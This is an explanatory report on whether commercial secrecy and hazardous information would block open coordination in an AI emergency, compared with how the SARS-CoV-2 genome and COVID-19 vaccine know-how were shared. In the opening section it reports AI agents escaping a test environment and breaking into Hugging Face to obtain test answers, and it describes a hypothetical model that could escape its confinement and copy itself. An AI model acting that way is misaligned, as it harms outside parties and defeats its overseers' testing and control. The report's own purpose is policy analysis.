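# Whether commercial secrecy and hazardous information prevent COVID-style open coordination in an AI emergency

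## What people would need to share in an AI emergency

In 2020 scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, along with their early findings, and laboratories everywhere could work from the same data within days or weeks. Open coordination means responding to an emergency this way, by publishing data and findings for anyone to use. It would be harder in an emergency involving artificial intelligence (AI), because competing companies would own much of the useful information and some of it could help attackers. How much harder depends on what people would need to share, which might be a one-line warning or a complete copy of a model.

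Specialists in AI security already treat information sharing as a priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible areas of work, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. They ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness.

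### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event or discovery involving an AI system that threatens serious harm, even if none has occurred yet, and needs several organisations to act within days or weeks. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that three events should trigger an international response with or without evidence of damage: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model, and a developer losing control of one. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

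The definition leaves out slow harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from chatbot conversations, which continues at a low level across a very large population and has no start date. That harm may well be serious, but a week of emergency coordination would do little about it.

AI emergencies fall into three kinds according to how they come to light: a developer finds a dangerous capability in testing, a model acts outside its limits, or someone carries out an attack with AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts crises by threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biology and cyberattack. That helps a government work out which powers it lacks, but for information sharing, who notices the emergency first matters more than the type of threat.

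When a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) finds a dangerous capability in testing, nobody else may know. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scenario. Tests show that an unreleased model can find new weaknesses in the software that confines it, and the safety staff fear that it could soon copy itself to a data centre elsewhere. The company's leaders continue anyway because a less careful competitor might get there first. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that early warning depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

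In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), on July 16 Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent, and on July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, so for five days the public had only the victim's account.

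Knowledge can be split in the same way when people use AI to carry out an attack, such as the state-sponsored computer espionage that Gomez and colleagues include among their ten test incidents. The developer may see someone misusing its model but not the damage, which happens on other people's systems, while the victim sees the damage but may not know that a model was involved. Existing plans for cyber incidents don't always help, either. The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that if someone makes a biological weapon with a model's guidance, nobody has broken into a computer, and a cyber plan would involve the wrong people.

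### From a warning to a copy of the model

The people who can reduce the harm might be the developer's own engineers, other developers with similar models, the owners of systems under attack, or a government agency. Among other things, they could ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute its output.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier models usually called SB 53, defines an AI model's weights as numerical parameters that are adjusted in training and help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Wasil and colleagues explain that a thief may get the use of the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, and that the weights cannot be "unreleased" afterwards.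 Giving outsiders access shares much less, because they send the model requests and receive its answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, so the developer can no longer withhold either the weights or access.

In general terms, the seven things that responders might need compare as follows.

| What responders might need | Who usually holds it | Would a rival gain? | Would an attacker gain? |
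|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that something is wrong | Whoever notices first: the developer, the victim or an outside tester | Hardly, beyond learning that a capability exists | A little, from knowing where to look |
| A description of the flaw | The finder, and usually the developer | Sometimes; a rival with the same flaw can mend its own model | Yes, until the fix is in place |
| The fix | The maker of the faulty system | Sometimes, if it reveals how the safeguards work | Somewhat, because a fix can give away the flaw |
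| Test results | The developer and any evaluators it admits | Yes, they show how far its models have come | Little from a summary, more from the detailed methods |
| Logs of what the model and its users did | The developer, the operator of the computers, the victim | Yes, they expose prompts, tools and customers | Yes, they can record a working attack step by step |
| Access to the model | The developer | Yes, by studying and imitating its answers | Yes, above all with the safeguards off |
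| The model weights | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight | Yes, the rival has the whole product | Yes, and permanently |

Much of this information is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and harm. The same description of a flaw can help an engineer fix it or an attacker exploit it.

The information in the lower rows is riskier to share than that in the upper rows, and much of an emergency response can probably do without it. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed a dozen unanswered questions, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts the models had received, how OpenAI noticed the breach, how fast it told the victim, and whether any of the harm was still going on. Answering them would not require sharing the weights or working attack code. But these are a policymaker's questions, raised after the event, and a company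 with an intruder in its network has narrower and more urgent ones. Some of the answers are also sensitive even in summary, since a good account of how the models got out would show competitors how OpenAI runs its tests and show everyone else where its containment was weak.

Other emergencies would require sharing items further down the table. If a developer announces that its model can find serious flaws in common software, the software's maintainers may need to use the model themselves to find and fix the flaws an attacker would find, because a summary of test results would not be enough.

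### Two separate reasons for silence

The standard term for the danger posed by true information is "information hazard." The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all a capable person needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to material that is already public, saving an attacker the search.

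So sharing even the information in the top row of the table carries some risk. If someone announces only that a model has found a way through a widely used defence, attackers still learn that a way exists and roughly where it is. Hiding the finding is also risky. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

Bostrom's term "information hazard" also covers more than attacks. Under adversarial risks, he lists the enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who threatens us, and the competitiveness hazard, where it strengthens a competitor who may intend no harm. A firm losing intellectual property to another firm is a special case of the competitiveness hazard. The two hazards need to be kept separate in an AI emergency, so "hazardous information" here means only true information that could help someone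 cause serious harm, and "commercial secrecy" means withholding information because competitors would gain from it.

The legal scholar Peter Swire made the same distinction for software in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006). Swire argued that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent judgements, one about security and one about competition. Either can favour openness, since disclosure may improve security and an open standard may attract customers. SB 53 also separates the two grounds. A developer may redact parts of its mandatory safety disclosures to protect its trade secrets, or to protect its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the justification as far as those concerns permit.

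For frontier AI, it is probably too strong to call commercial sensitivity and hazard "largely independent". Wasil and colleagues observe that many of the capabilities that make a model valuable also threaten security when misused. The most important information is therefore both commercially sensitive and hazardous, and outsiders have trouble telling which reason is keeping it from being shared. This matters because a payment or a confidentiality agreement can address a commercial loss, but a payment doesn't make a dangerous recipe safe to publish.

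Information can be commercially secret, hazardous, both or neither. The later cases fit the resulting grid roughly like this.

| | Little use to an attacker | Useful to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Little use to a rival | The SARS-CoV-2 genome and early findings; a bare warning from one government to another | Research papers on bird flu and AI protein design; unfixed flaws in shared software; the weaknesses behind the December 2026 warning about encryption |
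| Useful to a rival | Manufacturing know-how for COVID-19 vaccines | Findings that AI companies exchange through the Frontier Model Forum; the model in Project Glasswing; the weights of powerful open-weight models, public all the same; logs of AI accidents inside companies |

Some of these placements are debatable. A pathogen's genome is Bostrom's own example of a data hazard, and the SARS-CoV-2 genome is in the harmless corner of the grid mainly because the virus was already spreading, so its sequence added little to what an attacker could already get. Placements can also change over time, as when a software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix.

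Companies also have reasons for silence that the grid does not capture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. A firm that has just had an accident may worry about lawsuits long before it worries about rivals.

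### Who gets to know

A firm can share information with everyone, a trusted group, one government, or nobody outside the firm. Telling everyone reaches helpers the firm could not have identified in advance, but it also reaches attackers. Arnold and Llerena credit much of the early understanding of the Hugging Face breach to public discussion that included employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and sceptics. They also acknowledge that worries about information hazards and leaking intellectual property are real.

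A trusted group, or trusted consortium, is a closed group whose members share sensitive information under agreed rules. The Frontier Model Forum piloted its exchange among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim in July, is not one of them, which illustrates the usual weakness of a closed group, that an emergency can hit an organization outside it. The group also has to exist before the emergency. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the London policy institute Chatham House (2026), note that people built the response networks only while the crisis was under way in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

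Telling one government usually means incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a harmful or dangerous event. Information goes only from the company to the authority, and the reports can contain little detail. California's reporting system asks for the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, which lowers the barriers of commercial secrecy and hazardous information, but the state's emergency office receives little more than the information in the first row of the table.

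A firm is sometimes right to keep information to itself. If a flaw exists only in a model that runs on the company's own machines, its engineers may be able to fix it in an afternoon without anyone else needing to act. But the firm alone judges whether others are at risk, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives reasons to expect it to favour silence. The benefits of preparing to coordinate are spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever must slow down or keep staff in reserve. A company that stays vague about its plans also preserves its bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

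A company can share different information with different audiences. It could warn everyone, describe the flaw only to those who can fix it, and give the weights to nobody. For both COVID-19 and an AI accident in 2026, the questions are whether the people able to reduce the harm got what they needed in time, and what helped or stopped them. The obstacle may be something other than secrecy. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so people could have the right information and still wait. Mengesha and colleagues add that reporting duties presume a recipient able to trace an incident to its source, contain it and repair the damage. If the office receiving a prompt and complete report can do none of those things, the information has not reached people who can reduce the harm, even though nothing was kept secret from the office.

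## How the SARS-CoV-2 genome and early findings were shared

A genomics company in southern China had most of the SARS-CoV-2 genome by December 27, 2019, but the public could not download the genome until January 11, 2020. Government orders caused most of the fifteen-day delay, a queue at an American database caused some of it, and commercial secrecy caused little.

### From the first sequence to publication

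On December 24, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital took lung fluid from a 65-year-old deliveryman with pneumonia and sent it to Vision Medicals, a sequencing company. According to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Beijing magazine Caixin, the company found a new coronavirus that closely resembled the one behind SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. It phoned the doctor instead of sending a written result, and its executives went to Wuhan to talk to hospital and disease control officials. BGI, a much larger sequencing company, reached a similar result from another patient on December 29. A third company, CapitalBio Medlab, mistakenly reported SARS itself. Several Wuhan doctors, including Li Wenliang, sent that result to friends and colleagues on December 30, and it spread online and became the public's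 first alarm. The authorities punished Li and others for spreading rumours.

The Japan Times (2020) reported that three commercial labs had recognised a coronavirus but none went public. Government orders soon left them little choice. On January 1, a provincial health official phoned one company and ordered it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. On January 3, the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, banned institutions from publishing anything about the disease and told labs to hand over their samples or destroy them. Censors later suppressed Caixin's reporting on the delay, according to Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020).

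Commission officials said later that they wanted to prevent an accidental release and to have four state labs identify the virus at the same time. The Associated Press investigation *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) instead blamed tight control of information and competition within the Chinese public health system. The safety argument is reasonable for samples, but a sequence is text and can't infect anyone. Some scientists had a better reason to wait. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a draft of almost the whole genome by January 2, and Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* attributes the institute's silence to a concern for accuracy, since the first published SARS genome had contained errors.

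Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample on the afternoon of January 3 and had a complete genome by 2 a.m. on January 5. In TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*, he recalled sending it the same day to GenBank, a public genetic sequence database run by the US government. He also warned Chinese health officials. He and Edward Holmes, a collaborator in Sydney, then waited for the government to announce the findings.

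On January 9 the Chinese government confirmed a new coronavirus but released no sequence. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked for the data that day, and Science's *Mystery virus found in Wuhan resembles bat viruses but not SARS* reported that the decision to release it lay with the leaders of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). On January 11 Holmes phoned Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave for Beijing, and got his permission to publish. Holmes told the journalist Sian Powell that the file was online 52 minutes after it reached Sydney (*Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*). It went up on virological.org, a discussion forum run by Andrew Rambaut in Edinburgh. Holmes was in such a hurry that nobody checked the contents, according to Australian Doctor's *Professor Eddie Holmes*. The post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Holmes,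 2020), invited everyone to download, share and analyse the data, and asked only that users get in touch before publishing results in a journal.

By then GenBank already held two unpublished versions of the genome. Zhang's had arrived on January 5. Lili Ren, a virologist at a state institute in Beijing, had sent a nearly complete sequence on December 28, according to documents that Republicans released in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. GenBank checks submissions before publishing them, which can take days or weeks. The American broadcaster VOA reported that the US National Institutes of Health, which runs GenBank, told the committee that Ren's submission was incomplete and lacked information required for publication. That may justify not publishing the sequence, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed its significance.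 In The San Juan Daily Star, the virologist Jesse Bloom said the sequence would have strongly suggested to anyone reviewing it that a new coronavirus was behind the pneumonia in Wuhan.

The sources disagree on several dates, mostly because they count different events.

| Event | Dates given | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| First nearly complete sequence | December 27 or 28 | December 27 at Vision Medicals; Ren's submission followed a day later |
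| First complete genome | January 2, 3 or 5 | January 3, on China CDC's own account; the Wuhan institute's version of January 2 was a draft |
| First publication | January 10 or 11 | January 11 in Shanghai, Sydney and Edinburgh; the post carries the date January 10, which it still was in the Americas |
| Chinese government gives WHO the sequence | January 11 or 12 | January 12, as Caixin reported within weeks; the House Energy and Commerce Committee says January 11 |

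China CDC, the Wuhan institute and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences released their own sequences on January 12, one day after Zhang. China CDC gives its release date in *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

It is hard to say how much harm the delay in releasing the genome did, but the late confirmation that the virus spread between people probably did more. Scientists in Bangkok had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The Associated Press calculated from Chinese data that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between January 2 and January 30, but the genome was public for most of that period. Chinese officials did not confirm spread between people until January 20, and WHO waited at least two weeks after the genome's release for detailed data on patients.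 FOX 13 Seattle's *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020), a longer version of the same investigation, reports that WHO staff were already complaining privately in the second week of January that they could not judge how well the virus spread.

### What other scientists did with it

During the SARS outbreak, scientists finished sequencing the virus's genome in April 2003, two months after the epidemic's peak, according to STAT's *DNA sleuths read the coronavirus genome, tracing its origins* (2020). In 2020, scientists had the SARS-CoV-2 genome before most countries had a case, and two teams needed only the sequence to design a test and a vaccine. A group at the Charité hospital in Berlin designed the test using synthetic genetic material instead of a virus sample, and WHO published the protocol on January 13. On the same day, the American company Moderna and US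 government scientists settled the design of their vaccine, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16.

Other researchers began to study how the virus was evolving. The University of Edinburgh's *Report on phylogenetic analysis of nCoV-2019 genomes, 19 January 2020* (2020) compared the first genomes eight days after the release, and by January 24 scientists had completed nearly two dozen more. In late January, Zhang's team posted its own paper, *Complete genome characterisation of a novel coronavirus* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), as a preprint, which is a paper put online before peer review.

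Preprints then became a large part of the response. Fraser and colleagues (2021) counted more than 125,000 scientific articles about COVID-19 in the ten months after the first confirmed case, more than 30,000 of them on preprint servers. They also found that people read, cited and shared COVID-19 preprints more than other preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two biomedical servers. These measures of attention don't show how many of the findings were right, or how many changed what hospitals did.

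Researchers mapped about 1,600 genomes in the three years after the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, but they mapped about 20,000 SARS-CoV-2 genomes in three months. By May 2022 a service that combined the main international databases listed 10.9 million shared SARS-CoV-2 sequences, according to *Intelligent open science* (Johnson, Loffreda and colleagues, 2022), a study for the UK government based on documents, interviews and focus groups.

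Those are counts of deposits, and many deposits came late. Johnson and colleagues reproduce an analysis of sequences submitted up to May 2021 to GISAID, the database that received most of them. It measured the median time between taking a sample from a patient and submitting the sequence:

| Country or region | Genomes submitted | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 417,000 | 16 days |
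| Rest of Europe | 590,000 | 25 days |
| United States | 489,000 | 26 days |
| Japan | 37,000 | 79 days |
| Canada | 44,000 | 88 days |

Some labs may have shared their data earlier elsewhere, so the figures could overstate the delays. But a sequence that arrives after 88 days is of little use for spotting a new variant. About 63% of the sequences also lacked the patient's age and sex, and more than 95% lacked clinical details such as symptoms or vaccination. Johnson and colleagues concluded that scientists had shared sequences faster and more widely than ever before, but often too late or too incompletely to help.

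### Which conditions made openness possible

Public science doesn't fully explain the release, though people often cite it. Zhang had no shareholders to stop him, but state labs also had the genome and withheld it for more than a week. Working for the state removed a commercial obstacle and made it easier for the government to impose a political one. Universities have commercial motives too. Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiated Sharing of Pandemic Data, Models, and Resources*, point out that American law has given universities the rights to inventions from federally funded research since 1980, and that many now have offices to sell them.

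Credit for being first had a stronger effect, but it could favour either sharing or waiting. Holmes had already helped write the paper when the sequence went online, so the team could release the data and keep its claim to the discovery. Competition gave the other Chinese labs a reason to hold back until Zhang published. They then had no priority left to protect and published within a day. Researchers who were unsure of getting credit often waited. One told Johnson and colleagues that people had been "very jealous about our sequences" early in the pandemic. In a 2020 survey of 2,130 researchers in biology and medicine, the leading motives for sharing data were citation, co-authorship and greater impact, ahead of public benefit. People tend to make themselves look good in surveys, so the true gap may be wider.

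The main pledge by funders and journals came too late to explain the genome's release in January. On January 31 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, published the joint commitment to share data and findings on the new virus quickly. Older commitments, including a 2016 WHO policy in favour of publishing pathogen genomes as fast as possible, did not persuade the National Health Commission to do so. The pledges may have helped to produce the flood of preprints, although scientists had many other reasons to hurry. They had less influence on hospitals and public health agencies, which were bound by privacy law rather than by journals' rules. Denmark shared no sequences internationally for almost two months in early 2021, until parliament passed a law to settle doubts about data protection.

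Existing repositories made a clearer difference. Virological.org, GenBank and GISAID were all running before the pandemic, and a genome of about 30,000 letters is a small file in a standard format. Patients' medical records had no comparable repository. Johnson and colleagues describe how Health Data Research UK set up an international alliance in 2020 to connect close to 100 separate collections of COVID-19 data. The alliance ended up funding individual research projects instead and left no integrated system. The missing repository was only part of the problem, because medical records also raise privacy problems that a viral genome doesn't. GenBank's handling of Ren's sequence shows that a repository designed for ordinary science can be too slow in an emergency.

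Everyone had a reason to want data on the virus, but sharing it could hurt whoever found something first. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana detected the Omicron variant and uploaded its genome, and within three days WHO had designated it a variant of concern. Dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa the day after the announcement. Cape Town alone lost 56,000 hotel bookings, and losses like these give countries that depend on tourism a reason to delay sharing what they find. Tulio de Oliveira, one of the scientists who identified the variant, asked who would share early data again if the world kept punishing Africa for it.

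Officials also closed the labs of at least two scientists who had sequenced the virus. The day after the genome's release, the Shanghai health commission closed Zhang's lab for "rectification". Zhang denies that the lab stayed closed for long and disputes that the closure was retaliation. A later Associated Press investigation, in ABC News' *Toxic*, found that as early as January 6 officials in Beijing had shut the lab of another scientist who had sequenced the virus and barred researchers from working with that person. In 2024 Zhang slept outside the Shanghai lab in protest after the health centre that housed it evicted the team. Think Global Health traced the eviction to an expired collaboration agreement, and Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* reported that the protest appeared to have forced a reversal. Nobody has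 shown that publishing the genome led to the eviction, but young virologists elsewhere might well conclude that it did.

Finally, the raw sequence was worth little as property, because any lab with a patient sample and a sequencing machine could make its own. Secrecy returned with the products derived from it, which could make money. *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021), a collection of Associated Press investigations, reports that secret deals with test manufacturers crippled China's testing capacity early in the outbreak. Vaccine makers kept their manufacturing know-how to themselves, and this in turn affected the sharing of sequences. A policymaker told Johnson and colleagues that researchers had begun to ask why they should provide data when their own countries were not getting the vaccines.

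Of these conditions, secure credit and a working repository helped most, and low commercial value meant few people had a reason to resist sharing. But none of them was enough in the first days of January, and the genome came out when it did because two scientists decided not to wait for permission.

### GISAID and the price of control

GISAID is a compromise between openness and control. *From Open Access to Circular Health*, a profile of the virologist Ilaria Capua, describes how leading labs in the early 2000s kept bird flu sequences in password-protected databases that few people could enter. GISAID opened in 2008 to overcome the reluctance to share such data. In *Data, disease and diplomacy*, Elbe and Buckland-Merrett (2017) warned before the pandemic that nobody could take the sharing of virus data for granted.

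GISAID is free to use, but users must prove who they are, acknowledge the labs that supplied the data, and agree not to republish the data without the supplier's permission. GenBank and its partner databases in Europe and Japan let people use their contents without restriction. GISAID can copy their sequences, but they can't copy GISAID's, so GISAID soon had the most complete collection, with 98% of the sequences in recognised databases by 2022.

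Most of the researchers Johnson and colleagues interviewed thought GISAID had helped, and many doubted that a fully open database would have attracted as many deposits so quickly. Others suspected that it had only drawn deposits away from the open databases. More than 800 representatives of scientific organisations signed a letter asking labs to submit to the open databases. Each side is probably right about some depositors. Without GISAID, a British lab might have used GenBank, while a poorly funded lab that feared losing the credit might have shared nothing.

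The rules also gave one organisation, GISAID, the power to cut off people's access. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) describes a software developer in California who had trouble getting a data feed for a free tool that displays the virus's mutations. According to *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (Science Chronicle, 2025), GISAID suspended the people who wrote a report on the pandemic's origin in March 2023 and restored their access a day later. GISAID called the restoration a show of goodwill.

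The most serious dispute came in October 2025, when GISAID stopped regular data feeds to several services that track the virus's evolution, including Nextstrain, the most widely used. According to Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025), GISAID said that too few people were downloading a related data package to justify the work. Nextstrain replied that the package was a by-product and that it used the feed mainly to keep its public website up to date. In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID defended equal treatment of all users and complained of a small but vocal group that had sought extra permissions. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, assumed that the feed would not return. Their weekly analyses of GenBank's data continue, since no one can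 withdraw permission to use it.

By late 2025 an interruption was a nuisance, but Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* warns that it would be devastating in the acute phase of a pandemic. The terms of a controlled system for emergencies should therefore specify in advance who can suspend a user and who hears the appeal.

### Whether open virology was itself a hazard

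None of GISAID's controls was meant to stop an attacker. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, note that its access agreement doesn't require users to state what their research is for. They accept that openness helps with biological threats in most cases. They worry about a small subset of research on engineering viruses, where shared code, large datasets and step-by-step protocols reduce the skill a person would need to cause harm, by accident or on purpose.

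Preprints make this harder to manage, because they go online before any journal editor can object. Before COVID-19, medRxiv had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It then began to accept studies of SARS-CoV-2 on the grounds that people needed the results quickly. Smith and Sandbrink also found a paper that one server refused over public health concerns and another then posted. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) had already argued that emergency publishing strains the review of dual-use work, while calling the rapid spread of information vital to the response.

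Smith and Sandbrink propose keeping the riskiest material in repositories that screen users, or letting researchers run a model or query a dataset without receiving a copy. They also propose reviewing risky projects before work begins, when researchers can still change the design.

Defenders of openness have mostly argued against restriction in general rather than against Smith and Sandbrink's proposal. *Open Science at PLOS Pathogens* (2023) argues that public sharing makes research easier to trust and reproduce, and lets more of the world take part. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) reports warnings that limits on pathogen data could impede science and international collaboration, and cites WHO's view that sharing genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The two sides were closer by 2026, when *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommended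 tiered access for high-risk data and rejected blanket restrictions, a position close to Smith and Sandbrink's.

The critique has little force against the January 2020 release, since the virus was already spreading and secrecy would mainly have delayed the tests. It is stronger against some of the later work, such as detailed datasets on how mutations change a virus, which help vaccine designers but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The disagreement over that work is about whether a gatekeeper can keep out the few dangerous users without also excluding researchers who lack a famous institution behind them. Smith and Sandbrink admit that their proposed controls might obstruct science and still fail to prevent misuse. They also expect some scientists to claim a security concern to avoid showing sloppy or invented data, so they want independent reviewers to check the material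 whenever someone makes that claim.

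## Trade secrets and COVID-19 vaccines

Unlike the SARS-CoV-2 genome, the instructions for making a vaccine were worth a great deal of money. *Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Abbott, 2023), a study of ten vaccine developers for the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that in 2022 Pfizer took in $37.8 billion from its COVID-19 vaccine and Moderna $18.4 billion. The need was as urgent as it had been for the genome, but neither company shared its manufacturing secrets openly. Owners who did share secrets did so mostly under contract, with partners they had chosen. Competition authorities helped by clearing some exchanges between rivals within days.

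### What a vaccine maker keeps secret

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but the owner has to describe the invention publicly. Little stays secret once the patent application is published, about 18 months after filing. Much of the technology in the mRNA vaccines was described in patents that were public before the pandemic.

Patents often leave out how to make the product in bulk. In August 2020, Price, Rai and Minssen warned in *Knowledge transfer for large-scale vaccine manufacturing* that rapid mass production would require firms to share how to make a vaccine as well as what it contains. An mRNA vaccine consists of genetic instructions wrapped in tiny particles of fat, called lipid nanoparticles, that carry them into cells. A new manufacturer has to learn how to form those particles consistently in large batches, which suppliers' ingredients work, and how to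 recognise a bad batch.

*Compelling trade secret sharing* separates recorded data from the uncodified "know-how" and "show-how" that only staff have, and argues that the uncodified part may be much harder to obtain by force, both legally and practically. Courts can order a company to hand over documents more easily than they can make its engineers teach well. Abbott adds that national laws rarely allow compulsory licences for trade secrets the way they do for patents, although governments can take property for public purposes if they pay for it.

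### The COVID-19 Technology Access Pool

Early in the pandemic, Carlos Alvarado Quesada, then president of Costa Rica, thought that wealthy countries alone could not make enough vaccine for billions of people. In late May 2020, he and WHO launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP). Its founding text, WHO's *Solidarity Call to Action*, asked owners of vaccines, treatments and tests to license their rights worldwide without favouring any one manufacturer, or to promise not to enforce those rights during the pandemic. It also asked them to share the knowledge and data needed for production. The main channel for licences was the Medicines Patent Pool, an existing body that obtains licences from patent owners and passes them on to other manufacturers.

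Everything in the call was voluntary. Another 37 governments joined Costa Rica, but the United States, Britain and Germany, where Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and BioNTech are based, did not.

The industry rejected the pool before it opened. At a briefing on May 28, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called it "nonsense" and said that taking away intellectual property while companies were investing billions was dangerous (FDAnews, *Pharma CEOs slam WHO's patent sharing pool for COVID-19 products*). AstraZeneca's chief executive said he had not heard of it. The industry's international federation, IFPMA (2020), said that intellectual property had made collaboration possible, and that companies should fit their licences to each product and country, as they had already done for HIV and hepatitis C drugs.

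The federation's head, Thomas Cueni, also said the focus on patents was misplaced because know-how was the larger issue. KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, replied in *AstraZeneca, Pfizer, IFPMA on the WHO COVID-19 Pool* that the pool covered know-how, data and cell lines. If Cueni was right about know-how, that was a reason to want such a pool.

C-TAP staff met privately with Moderna and BioNTech over the following year, according to minutes described in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaccine companies and the U.S. government snubbed WHO initiative* (2021). Neither joined, although the pool would have let them collect royalties. The companies preferred to license a few factories they chose themselves, and expected to use mRNA against malaria, HIV and cancer too. Royalties on one vaccine would probably not have made up for training future competitors in those markets.

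Amnesty International's *Double Dose of inequality* (2021) reported that no vaccine manufacturer had shared patents or know-how through C-TAP by September 2021. Most of the licences C-TAP received came from public institutions.

| Date | Who licensed it | What the pool received |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Spanish National Research Council | A test for antibodies |
| May 2022 | US National Institutes of Health | 11 early-stage technologies, including vaccine candidates, tests and research tools |
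| July 2023 | Medigen, a Taiwanese company | A finished vaccine, with patents and know-how |
| August 2023 (announced) | Spanish National Research Council | A prototype vaccine |
| August 2023 (announced) | University of Chile | A test for antibodies |

The American licences included a method for holding the virus's spike protein in the shape that makes it most useful in a vaccine. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both depend on that method. From May 2022 the pool therefore held an important part of their design, but it still had nobody to teach a factory how to make them.

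According to WHO's *Medigen License to C-TAP*, Medigen's licence was the first for a vaccine and the first from any private company. It came after WHO had declared the emergency over. Anderson (2023) reported in *WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence from Private Pharmaceutical Company* that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna never joined C-TAP. Amnesty International (2022) found that, in early 2022, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson were also still refusing to share their technology through WHO.

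Pfizer did license its COVID-19 pill through the Medicines Patent Pool in November 2021. In Citeline's *Pfizer’s Bourla On Paxlovid Patent Deal*, Bourla explained why the company would not do the same for its vaccine. A generic drug company can usually work out how to make a pill once it has permission to use the patents. A vaccine licence is worth much less without training, which would have revealed more of what Pfizer and BioNTech wanted to keep secret.

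### Copying a vaccine without its maker

On June 21, 2021, WHO then announced a centre in South Africa that would develop an mRNA vaccine without help from the technology's owners and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to produce it. The centre, usually called the mRNA hub, consists of the biotechnology company Afrigen in Cape Town, the vaccine maker Biovac and the South African Medical Research Council.

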